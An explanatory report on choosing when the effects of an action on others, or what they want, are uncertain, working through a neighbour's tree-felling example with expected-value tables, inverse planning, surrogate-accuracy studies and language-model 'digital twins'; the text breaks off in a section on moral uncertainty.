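# Choosing when you do not know how your action affects others or what they want

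## What can be unknown about how an action affects others?

An action often affects people who had no part in choosing it, and the person acting may not know whether it will help them, harm them or make little difference. Researchers in several fields study this problem. Decision theorists study how to choose when results are uncertain, and they propose rules for weighing possible gains against possible losses. Moral philosophers ask which of those rules a person may apply to someone else's life, and welfare economists ask how to combine the interests of many people. Psychologists and experimental economists observe what people do when they cannot tell how their choices affect others.

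Suppose Ana wants to cut down a tree on her land that stands beside her neighbour Ben's house. Ben's rooms would get more light, which he may welcome, but he would lose his shade and his screen from the road, which he may value a great deal. Ana does not know Ben well, so she has to judge how good or bad the change would be for him and decide what to do based on that judgement.

### Effects on people who did not choose them

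Economists call an effect like the one on Ben an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) gives pollution as the traditional negative example. A factory owner counts the direct costs of production but not the costs to other people, such as a lower quality of life for a homeowner near the smokestack. The private cost is then lower than the social cost (the total cost to everyone), so the factory produces more than it would if its owner bore the full social cost. Research is a positive example. A firm profits from its own products but usually not from the discoveries that others build on its findings, so firms left to themselves do too little research.

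Economists have never quite agreed on a definition of "externality". Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, traces the main modern version to Kenneth Arrow, who in 1969 treated externalities as unpriced effects of one agent's activity on another's welfare. Mathematically, something Ana chooses appears directly in Ben's utility function. Other economists wanted to reserve the word for accidental side effects, because otherwise it covers nearly every unpriced dealing between people. In what follows, an externality is an effect of an action on someone who did not choose it and whose gain or loss the agent does not automatically bear. The effect can be intended or accidental, so a surprise party and drifting smoke both count.

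The two classic remedies for externalities both require information that Ana lacks. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause, which somebody must first measure. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could reach an efficient result by bargaining. Helbling explains that bargaining works only if property rights are clear, transaction costs are low, and neither uncertainty nor one-sided knowledge interferes. Here the knowledge is one-sided, because Ben knows what his shade is worth to him and Ana does not.

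### Preference, welfare and utility

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes or of risky options. People usually rank the uses they can make of things rather than the things themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. An onlooker who doesn't know her purpose cannot tell which she would choose.

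Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective list theories. On all of them except the crudest desire theory, what a person wants can differ from what is best for them. People may want something because they are misinformed, or for reasons that have little to do with their own lives, such as concern for others, loyalty to a tradition or a view about justice. Ben might want the tree to stay for the sake of the owls in it, even though his own life would go better with more light.

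Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a person. Economists once took it to be a quantity of pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then found ways to derive numbers from people's preferences about gambles. Suppose Ben would be equally content with things as they are and with a gamble that gives him a 0.8 chance of a brighter kitchen and a 0.2 chance of a noisy bedroom. If we set the utility of the present at 0 and the brighter kitchen at 20, the noisy bedroom must be −80, because 0.8×20 − 0.2×80 = 0.

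Numbers obtained in this way form an interval scale, like degrees Celsius. The relative sizes of the differences between them are meaningful, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Doubling all of Ben's numbers, for example, would still describe the same preferences. The method therefore doesn't establish how a unit of Ben's utility compares with a unit of Ana's. Saying that one person's gain is larger than another person's loss is an interpersonal comparison, which requires a further judgement.

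### Outcome, impact and moral uncertainty

A man with flu goes to work without knowing whether he will infect a colleague. Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behavior*, call this outcome uncertainty, which means not knowing what will result from an action. He may also not know how badly the illness would affect her if she caught it. This is impact uncertainty, which means not knowing how good or bad a given result would be for the person affected. A donor can face both, since the money may never arrive and, if it does, may improve someone's life a great deal or hardly at all.

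Kappes and colleagues link outcome uncertainty to the agent's causal responsibility for an event, and impact uncertainty to the other person's welfare. They report that laypeople can reliably tell the two apart in realistic scenarios. Their experiments, covered in a later section, suggest that people respond to the two quite differently. Terminology varies, and *The Role of Interpersonal Uncertainty in Prosocial Behavior* (2024), an economics working paper, uses "interpersonal uncertainty" for not knowing how one's decisions affect others' utility.

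Kappes and colleagues acknowledge that standard decision theory does not distinguish outcome uncertainty from impact uncertainty. The line between them also depends on how outcomes are described. If infecting a colleague with weak lungs counts as a different outcome from infecting a healthy one, some of the impact uncertainty becomes outcome uncertainty. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different evidence. A tree surgeon can tell Ana how much more light will reach Ben's windows, but to learn how much Ben values that light, she needs to know something about him.

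Moral uncertainty is doubt about basic claims of what is good or right, and it can remain even when someone knows all the facts. A shopper choosing between chicken and lentils may know exactly how the chicken lived and died and still be unsure how much its suffering counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone who thinks it 49 per cent likely that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and who can benefit a human being very slightly by doing those animals massive harm. It seems reckless to go ahead merely because the animals are slightly more likely not to have moral standing, but philosophers disagree about what rule should replace "follow the likelier view". Ana has a mild form of this doubt if she wonders whether the owls have a claim of their own.

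### The doctor with three drugs

Can we say what Ana ought to do when she does not know what her action will do? The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the standard case in a 1991 paper, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is only a nuisance. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot find out which is which.

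In the fact-relative sense of "ought", Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, as a fully informed doctor would. In another sense, she plainly ought to prescribe A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for taking this second sense seriously. First, we would blame Jill for gambling on B even if it turned out to be the cure, but not for prescribing A. Second, Jill needs guidance she can act on, and she cannot follow the instruction "give him the one that works" because she does not know which drug that is.

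Philosophers divide the second sense further. The evidence-relative "ought" depends on what Jill's evidence supports, and the belief-relative "ought" depends on what she believes. If she were convinced, without grounds, that B was the cure, her beliefs would favour B while her evidence still favoured A. Some philosophers hold that "ought" really has only one of these meanings, and others accept several. Ana's problem does not depend on which view is right, so long as some standard takes account of what a person is in a position to know. This report uses "ought" in the evidence-relative sense unless otherwise stated.

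Jackson's case is also a counterexample to a rule that many people would find natural, which is to do whatever is most likely to be best. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of being the best. A has no chance, because Jill knows that one of the other two would do better. She can still be right to choose A, even though she is certain that it is the wrong choice given the facts.

### The expected-value rule

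B has an upside only slightly better than A's and a downside that is far worse. The expected-value rule turns that thought into arithmetic. List the possible outcomes of an option, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results:

EV(option) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each p is the probability of one outcome if the agent takes the option, and each v is the value of that outcome. Under the rule, the agent ought to choose the option with the highest total.

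The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns +100 to a complete cure, +90 to a partial cure and −100 to John's death. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of 0.5×100 − 0.5×100 = 0, against 90 for A. With these figures, Jill would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that B was the cure before it had a higher expected value than A. But −100 is a mild figure for a death when curing a rash counts for +100. If death were set at −10,000, she would need to be more than 99.9 per cent sure.

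The usual defence of weighting outcomes by their probability is a mathematical result called a representation theorem. The theorem starts from conditions on choice that each look reasonable on their own. One of them is the sure-thing principle. Suppose you ought to choose an option if it rains, you ought to choose it if it stays dry, and you cannot affect the weather. Then you ought to choose it. Given a full set of such conditions, numbers can be assigned to the outcomes so that the permissible options are exactly those with the highest probability-weighted sum.

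The theorem guarantees that suitable numbers exist, but not that they equal amounts of welfare. A person could satisfy every condition and still give a loss of 80 units of welfare far more than four times the weight of a gain of 20. Using amounts of welfare in the formula, as Ana will in a moment, adds the assumption that she should be neutral about risk to welfare, neither avoiding nor seeking it.

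It also matters whether we treat the rule as a standard of right action or as a procedure to follow before acting. Jill's calculation is short enough to do by hand. But for someone who has two seconds to decide, or whose action has more effects than anyone could list, calculating may be a poor method even if the rule is the right standard.

### The tree in numbers

Ana gains 30 if she fells the tree. She thinks there is a 0.5 probability that Ben gains 20, a 0.2 probability that it makes no difference to him and a 0.3 probability that he loses 80. Leaving the tree alone counts as 0 for both of them. For simplicity, one unit is worth the same to Ana as to Ben. Ben is also well informed and thinks only of his own life in this matter, so his preferences and his welfare agree.

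| How felling turns out for Ben | Probability | Ben | Ana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He enjoys the light | 0.5 | +20 | +30 | +50 |
| It makes no difference to him | 0.2 | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| He misses the shade and the screen | 0.3 | −80 | +30 | −50 |
| Expected value | | −14 | +30 | +16 |

The expected effect on Ben is 0.5×20 + 0.2×0 − 0.3×80 = −14. Adding Ana's gain gives +16, so she should fell the tree if she applies the expected-value rule to their combined gains and losses.

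Felling probably helps Ben, at least in the sense that a gain is the most likely single result and more likely than a loss, but it does not help him on average. Going by Ana's estimates, he should reject it if he considers only himself, even though it has the better total. "Probably helps", "helps on average" and "best in total" are three different tests, and people who say "it will be good for him, most likely" in conversation can shift from one to another without anybody noticing.

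How much the tests' results differ depends on how much Ben would lose in the bad case. If he stood to lose less than about 33, felling would help him on average as well. If he stood to lose more than about 133, the expected total would be negative. Suppose he stood to lose 140. The chance that felling turns out better in total is still 0.7, but the expected total is now −2. As in Jill's case, Ana would be right to leave the tree standing even though felling it would more likely than not have been the better act.

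If Ana ignored Ben, she would count her gain of 30 but not the harm to him. A tax like Pigou's, set at the expected harm of 14, would make her take that harm into account, but she would still fell the tree. The tax would not make Ben better off unless somebody gave him the money.

All of this depends on disputable assumptions, and later sections return to each. Ana's probabilities may be more exact than anything she knows about Ben. The 20 and the 80 are her guesses about another person's life. Adding the columns lets a benefit to her offset a loss to him, which he might not accept. The calculation also assumes that the decision is hers to make alone, when she could ask him.

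## How can one judge what an outcome is worth to someone else?

Ana can improve her guesses about Ben by imagining herself in his place, finding out what most people in his position prefer, listening to what he says, or looking at what he does. Each method can mislead her. Utility in this section measures preference, not welfare, so Ana is trying to judge how strongly Ben would want or reject a result if he understood it.

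### Imagining oneself in the other person's place

Suppose you have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and want to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses this example to introduce everyday judgements about other people's utility. He writes such a judgement as a formula:

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Aᵢ is person i's position, meaning all their resources, economic or otherwise. Rᵢ lists the traits that explain why this person's tastes differ from other people's, such as the effects of genes, education and experience. V stands for the psychological laws that determine how much utility a person with given traits gets from a given position. Harsanyi assumes these laws are the same for everyone, so two people with the same traits, in the same position, would get the same utility. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on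 interpersonal utility comparisons*, describes the mental exercise that goes with this assumption. The observer imagines living the other person's life and fully adopts that person's preferences, a condition Harsanyi called the "similarity postulate".

Projection is the error of imagining oneself in another person's position but keeping one's own traits. Ana works in an office all day and loves a bright kitchen in the evening. If she pictures Ben's house with the tree gone and how pleased she would be, she has worked out V for Ben's position and her own traits. Ben may work nights and sleep until noon, so he may not want the extra light.

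Telling people to think of the other person does not reliably remove the error. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* examined how people would decide for a dying partner. Participants believed they should follow their partner's wishes, yet they could not entirely put their own aside. The study also suggests that some wrong predictions come from differences in risk preferences rather than from misjudging what the partner wants. A husband might know his wife would prefer recovery to death, and death to severe disability, and still misjudge how large a risk of disability she would accept for a chance of recovery.

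Some projection is reasonable, though. Ana's own reaction is one observation of how a person responds to light and shade, and if she knows nothing else about Ben, ignoring it would waste information. She goes wrong if she gives it too much weight or keeps relying on it after learning that Ben is unlike her.

Harsanyi accepts that nobody knows the true form of V and that we should expect significant errors, especially about people from a very different culture or social background. He thinks we judge ordinary pleasures and calamities more accurately. It is harder when a group of people claim to get great enjoyment from an esoteric kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy, since he may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it or deceive themselves. Ben's shade is closer to an ordinary pleasure, but a tree can also matter to someone for reasons that a neighbour would not guess.

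*Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* objects that an observer cannot fully identify, in imagination, with someone whose traits the observer could not have without becoming a different person. It proposes that observers rely on sympathy, an attitude of care and concern, instead of empathy. This makes little practical difference for Ana, because to care about Ben in the right way, she still has to find out what light and shade do for him.

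### Averages and the person's own words

Evidence about many people can correct Ana's tendency to generalise from herself. If a survey of households beside recently felled trees found that 50% were glad, 20% did not mind and 30% were sorry, Ana could use those figures as her probabilities.

Such figures are limited because they are the same for every neighbour. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites a national survey in which 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A doctor who applied the majority view to everyone would be wrong about one person in four. Ana can narrow the group, for instance to people who work from home, but this helps only if people with that trait tend to have different preferences from everyone else. Members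 of even the narrowest group will still disagree about some things.

What Ben says is evidence about Ben in particular, but people often have not thought about the exact situation that arises. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write an advance directive (instructions for their future medical care), and that existing directives often don't cover the circumstances. People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients kept stable preferences about end-of-life care but roughly 30 per cent changed theirs unpredictably. A remark Ben made about the tree five years ago may no longer hold. A later section discusses whether Ana should ask him now and whether he would answer truthfully.

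### Working backwards from choices

People's choices can also show what they want, if the observer considers the costs of the alternatives. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that even young children reason this way. On this account, we assume that other people choose the action with the highest expected reward minus cost, and then look for rewards and costs that would make the observed action the best one. This is a theory of how people interpret one another, and it could be true even if nobody actually decides by such a calculation.

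In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were nearer. The puppet had chosen each snack equally often, but the children concluded that it preferred crackers, because it had chosen them when the effort was equal. In another experiment, the experimenters put cookies on a low box and crackers on a high one, and two puppets took the cookies. The children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and that the other liked both equally. When the experimenters asked which puppet could not climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

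Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give this kind of reasoning a mathematical form. The observer begins with a list of hypotheses about what the other person wants and gives each a prior probability, which is its probability before the observation. Next comes a model of choice, which gives the probability of each action under each hypothesis. A common model is

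P(action) ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the action)

where the number β sets how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and the observer learns nothing from watching. As β grows, the person almost always takes the best option. Finally, Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients:

P(hypothesis | action) = P(action | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(action)

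The result is the posterior probability of the hypothesis, meaning its probability once the observer has taken the action into account. P(action) is the numerator summed over all the hypotheses, so the posteriors add up to 1.

Baker and colleagues compared this procedure with human judgement. They showed 16 people 99 animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall, and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal on the other side of the gap, since it could have taken the shortcut. They did not draw this inference when the dot took the same path around a solid wall. The version of the model that fitted the answers best allowed the dot to change its goal on the way.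 The experiment supports the account of how people reason, but it is weak evidence of how often they are right, because the participants had only three goals to consider and the researchers had told them the rules of the maze.

### Ben plants a shrub

Ana now sees Ben on his side of the fence, planting a kind of shrub that people usually buy for shade. She estimates how likely he would be to do this under each hypothesis about him: 0.1 if he would gain from the felling, 0.3 if it would make no difference to him and 0.6 if he would lose.

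| Effect of felling on Ben | Prior | Chance that he plants the shrub | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Unaffected | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Loses 80 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.29 | 1 |

Dividing each product by 0.29 gives the posterior probability. The expected effect on Ben falls from −14 to about −46 (0.17×20 − 0.62×80). Adding Ana's gain of 30 brings the total to about −16, down from +16, so under the expected-value rule she should leave the tree standing.

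Her conclusion depends much more on whether the shrub has anything to do with shade than on the 0.6. If she halves the 0.6 to 0.3, the total is still slightly negative, at −1. But if Ben chose the shrub for its flowers, and would have been equally likely to plant it under all three hypotheses, the probabilities do not change and felling is again the better option.

Not acting is also evidence. If Ben could have planted such a shrub but did not, the chances in the third column become 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The expected effect on him then rises to about −1 and the total to +29. Before looking over the fence, Ana should give a probability of 0.29 to seeing the shrub and 0.71 to not seeing it. The average of the two expected effects, weighted by these probabilities, is the original −14.

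The shrub changes only the probabilities. The 20 and the 80 are still guesses, and a later section discusses how to compare them with Ana's own 30.

### Opposite preferences can fit the same choices

Ana's estimates assume that Ben knows what he likes and acts on it reasonably well, but people often don't. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who treats every choice as a preference plus random error might predict the next cigarette perfectly and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

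The model of choice therefore includes systematic mistakes. One is a false belief, such as not knowing that a shop has closed. Another is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and more gently as the delay grows. If a reward d days away counts for 1/(1+d) of its full value, then $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now instead. Yet the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and will reverse that preference when the thirtieth day comes.

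In the main example from Evans and colleagues, a person can eat at a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. She eats doughnuts on two of three outings. On the third, she takes a long detour to the café to avoid passing the doughnut shop. Under a model without temptation, her choices imply that she prefers doughnuts. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour can be explained as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 per cent also said that she preferred the café. Given the reported margin of 7 points either way, this is not a clear majority, but it is evidence against the idea that people simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one.

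Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without assumptions about a person's mistakes, their behaviour is compatible with any preferences at all. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a computer program to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. They explain behaviour with a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π (a rule for what the person does in every situation). A pair of p and R fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

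For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. We can therefore replace the explanation that Ben likes shade and chooses well with one in which he hates shade and always chooses what he likes least. If the first explanation uses planner p and reward function R to produce his policy π, the second uses −R and the reversed planner −p, which treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. Ben might also have no preferences and just happen to follow π. Watching him for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

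Armstrong and Mindermann argue that one cannot identify a person's preferences by choosing the simplest explanation of his behavior, as scientists often do with theories that fit the data equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the planner (how the person chooses) and the reward (what he wants) adds only a short instruction, so simplicity cannot separate his preferences from their exact opposite. Some absurd explanations are also close to the shortest possible, such as one in which a person values doing whatever he does. They argue that a sensible account would be longer because it must include details of human bias, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. They call this last claim a conjecture and offer mostly qualitative support for it. The simplicity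 results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition.

An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about one another's preferences, which they could not do without already sharing such assumptions. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest one of them. By default, we assume that people dislike effort and find outcomes rewarding, and we consider that someone might enjoy the effort itself only when that default doesn't explain what they do.

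Ana can dismiss the theory that Ben is perfectly perverse, although no observation of him refutes it. Smaller mistakes deserve more attention, since he may have bought the shrub on impulse or without knowing how tall it will grow. His words do not solve the problem either, because speaking is also behaviour, and she needs some view of when he means what he says and knows what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values change with the order of the questions.

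### How well relatives predict patients' choices

Doctors often treat patients who can no longer decide for themselves. In most American states, they then turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgement. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to a patient who can still answer and ask which treatments the patient would want. They separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answers.

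David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90 per cent of the 151 scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life. Surrogates correctly predicted what patients wanted about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

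Later work has found similar average agreement, with wide variation. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71 per cent across results on conditions that impair thinking. Half of the results fell between 64 and 75 per cent, and the full range was 33 to 100 per cent. Studies of other groups have found much less agreement. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35 per cent of surrogates shared the patient's goals for end-of-life care.

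The evidence is mixed on whether conversation helps surrogates predict what patients want. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, which the dementia review includes, earlier discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, reviews other research and concludes that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they do not know. If that is right, talking may increase people's confidence more than their knowledge. Listening to someone explain what matters and why may still help more than the brief exchanges most families have had.

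A percentage of correct predictions can also mislead when nearly everyone wants the same thing. In a 2013 study of stroke treatment, also entitled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered four scenarios. Agreement was 76.5 per cent overall and 96 per cent in the easiest scenario, a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right more often than the surrogates.

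Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 97.5 per cent of both patients and surrogates saying "yes", we would expect them to agree about 95.1 per cent of the time even if the surrogates knew nothing about their own patients. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ 0.049, or about 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the hardest scenario, about joining a certain kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, which is no better than chance. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates in general are no more reliable than chance. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 68 per cent figure if chance means tossing a coin, but the stroke results show that surrogates can agree with patients at a high rate while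 knowing very little about them as individuals.

The difference matters to Ana if she consults a friend of Ben's. Suppose the friend gives the right answer 68 per cent of the time, whichever of the three cases is true, and is equally likely to give either wrong answer. If he says that Ben would lose from the felling, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a loss from 0.3 to about 0.65 and lowers the total to about −17. His answer would be worth about as much as the shrub. A friend who says that everybody would like more light is right for half of the people in Ben's position, but his answer gives Ana no reason to change her estimates.

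Surrogates sometimes disagree with patients because they put the patient's well-being first, not because they mispredict the patient's preferences. In one study cited in the life-story paper, whose participants were mainly white, educated American women, 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. The tests also use imagined illnesses, and Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that surrogates may do worse in real cases, when they are stressed or grieving and the medical facts are harder to follow.

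### Statistical predictors

Relatives are right only about two thirds of the time, and a doctor who does not know the patient might do as well by following a simple rule. In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tested one based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse. In the scenarios from the earlier studies that had the necessary data, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent.

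The rule tied with surrogates even though it used no facts about the individual beyond the medical situation. Both figures are higher than the 68 per cent in the full review, probably because the selected scenarios were easier and involved familiar matters such as coma and resuscitation. Many scenarios also described the patient's chances only in words, so the researchers had to decide whether each description counted as good or bad. They expect a rule with more data about patients to predict better than surrogates, but they did not test one.

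Annette Rid and David Wendler made a fuller proposal in 2014, which they called a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use traits such as age, gender, education and religion to estimate what a particular patient would want.

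Critics object that a decision about a patient's body should reflect that patient's own values. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* summarises the objection as a claim that the predictor threatens autonomy because it relies on correlations with traits such as race, age or socioeconomic status. Suppose most women of a patient's age and religion would refuse a ventilator, and a model correctly predicts from this that she would too. She might agree with the decision and still resent the way doctors reached it. A defender can reply that a relative's guess may rest on cruder generalisations, or on the relative's own wishes.

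People who have acted as surrogates raise more practical worries. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, 21 of whom supported using predictors. They wanted surrogates to keep control of the decision, and they feared that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care or that the results would be biased against minority groups. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, so a prediction of the patient's wishes would not have helped them.

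### Language models that stand in for one person

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, try to answer the autonomy objection by using data about the individual. They would take a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of writing) and train it further on material from the patient's life, such as messages or social media posts. Its predictions would then draw on the patient's own reasons and values, as far as these appear in the patient's writing.

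Researchers have tested a related idea outside medicine called a "digital twin", a language model that receives one person's real answers to some questions and has to answer new ones as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results from an earlier data set in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. The twins' accuracy was about 0.72. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also divided this figure by the participants' consistency in repeating their own answers, which gave 0.88.

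A score of 0.88 does not show how much data about the individual improved the twin's accuracy. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins that had full personal data with twins that had only demographic data, using a measure that gives partial credit for answers close to the right one. The twins with full data scored 0.748 and those with demographic data scored 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Random guessing scored 0.629. Detailed information about a person's answers therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with age, sex and similar facts.

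*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with personality questionnaires. The researchers gave models texts a person had written or, in a separate test, the person's true scores on five broad personality traits. In many of the tests, the answers stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. Such answers have a low average error because most people are near the average, so the researchers checked people with unusually high or low scores separately. They found convincing signs of individual prediction only for some models and traits, most clearly with GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so later models may do better.

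Ana would have the same problem if she asked a language model about Ben. A model that describes a typical neighbour will be nearly right about most people, but her decision depends on whether Ben is one of the people who would lose 80.

These results also weaken the personalised predictor's answer to the autonomy objection. If a model given a patient's messages predicts no better than it would from demographic facts, it may only appear to reflect that patient's values. The tests covered surveys and personality rather than treatment choices, and a model trained on years of someone's writing might do better. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the proposers' 2026 reply to their critics, maintains that the objections do not rule out developing the tool, which it still describes as "envisioned". A fair trial would need patients who can still state their own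 wishes, and would need to compare the personalised model with both a demographic model and the patients' relatives.

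## What if it is unclear what counts as good for them?

Suppose Ana finds out exactly what Ben wants. He tells her that he would like the tree gone, and everything he does fits with that. But the tree also screens his house from the road, and without it more traffic fumes would reach his bedroom and harm his health. Ben knows this and would still rather have the light. Even so, Ana may wonder whether felling the tree would be good for him, and the answer depends on what welfare consists in.

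### From what Ben wants to what benefits him

On the simplest desire theory, a person's life goes better when he gets what he wants. If that theory is true and Ana doesn't know what Ben wants, she is missing an ordinary fact about him. Once she learns what he wants, she also knows what would benefit him.

On other theories, she has more to learn. If welfare is pleasure, she needs to know how pleasant Ben's days would be without the tree, which may differ from what he expects. If some things, such as health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them, she should ask Ben about the light and also ask a doctor about the fumes.

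A more careful desire theory counts only informed preferences, which are what a person would want if he knew the relevant facts. Suppose Ben wants the tree gone only because he believes its roots are cracking his foundations, and a surveyor finds that they are not. Felling the tree would do nothing for what he really cares about, which is a sound house. The theory rightly ignores this mistaken wish, but Ana now has to predict what Ben would want if he were better informed, which nobody can observe.

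These questions are all factual once Ana has settled on a theory of what is good for someone. If she hasn't, she could know everything about Ben's wishes, moods and lungs and still not know whether she would be doing him good, because her impact uncertainty has become moral uncertainty.

### Preferences that the action would change

What Ana does might also change Ben's preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, distinguish two ways this can happen. People may learn something that bears on what they already want, or their basic wants may change in a way that no new information explains. Some theorists doubt that the second kind of change exists and hold that only our information changes.

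Suppose Ben now values the felling at −20. If the tree came down, he would take up gardening and within a year value the felling at +15. If it stayed, his view would not change. If he would change his mind because he discovered that he had underestimated how much he enjoys light, the later figure corrects the earlier one, and Ana should rely on it. But if he would have acquired new tastes, neither figure is an error, and she has to decide which preferences count.

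Counting only the later preferences has the odd consequence that Ana could justify almost anything Ben would later learn to like. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) imagines a similar case, in which a pill gives people preferences that are sure to be satisfied, such as a wish for the United States to have more inhabitants than Monaco. He thinks it would be rational to refuse the pill, because preferring something is a reason to bring it about, not to acquire preferences that are easy to satisfy.

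Counting only present preferences can also lead to bad choices. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a child who wants to be a firefighter and grows up to prefer tax accountancy. Parents who prepared him only for the fire service would have served him badly. Ana would have a stronger case for felling the tree if doing so were better for Ben by both sets of preferences, but here it is not.

### Three rules for acting on moral doubt

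To compare the rules philosophers have proposed, suppose Ana takes only two views seriously. Her credence (degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) is 0.6 that Ben's wishes are what matters and 0.4 that his health is. Felling is worth +10 to Ben on the first view and −120 on the second. Ana gains 30 from felling on either view. We assume for now that both views measure value on the same scale.

| What is good for Ben | Credence | Ben | Ana | Total if she fells the tree |
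|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting what he wants | 0.6 | +10 | +30 | +40 |
| Being healthy | 0.4 | −120 | +30 | −90 |
| Weighted by credence | | −42 | +30 | −12 |

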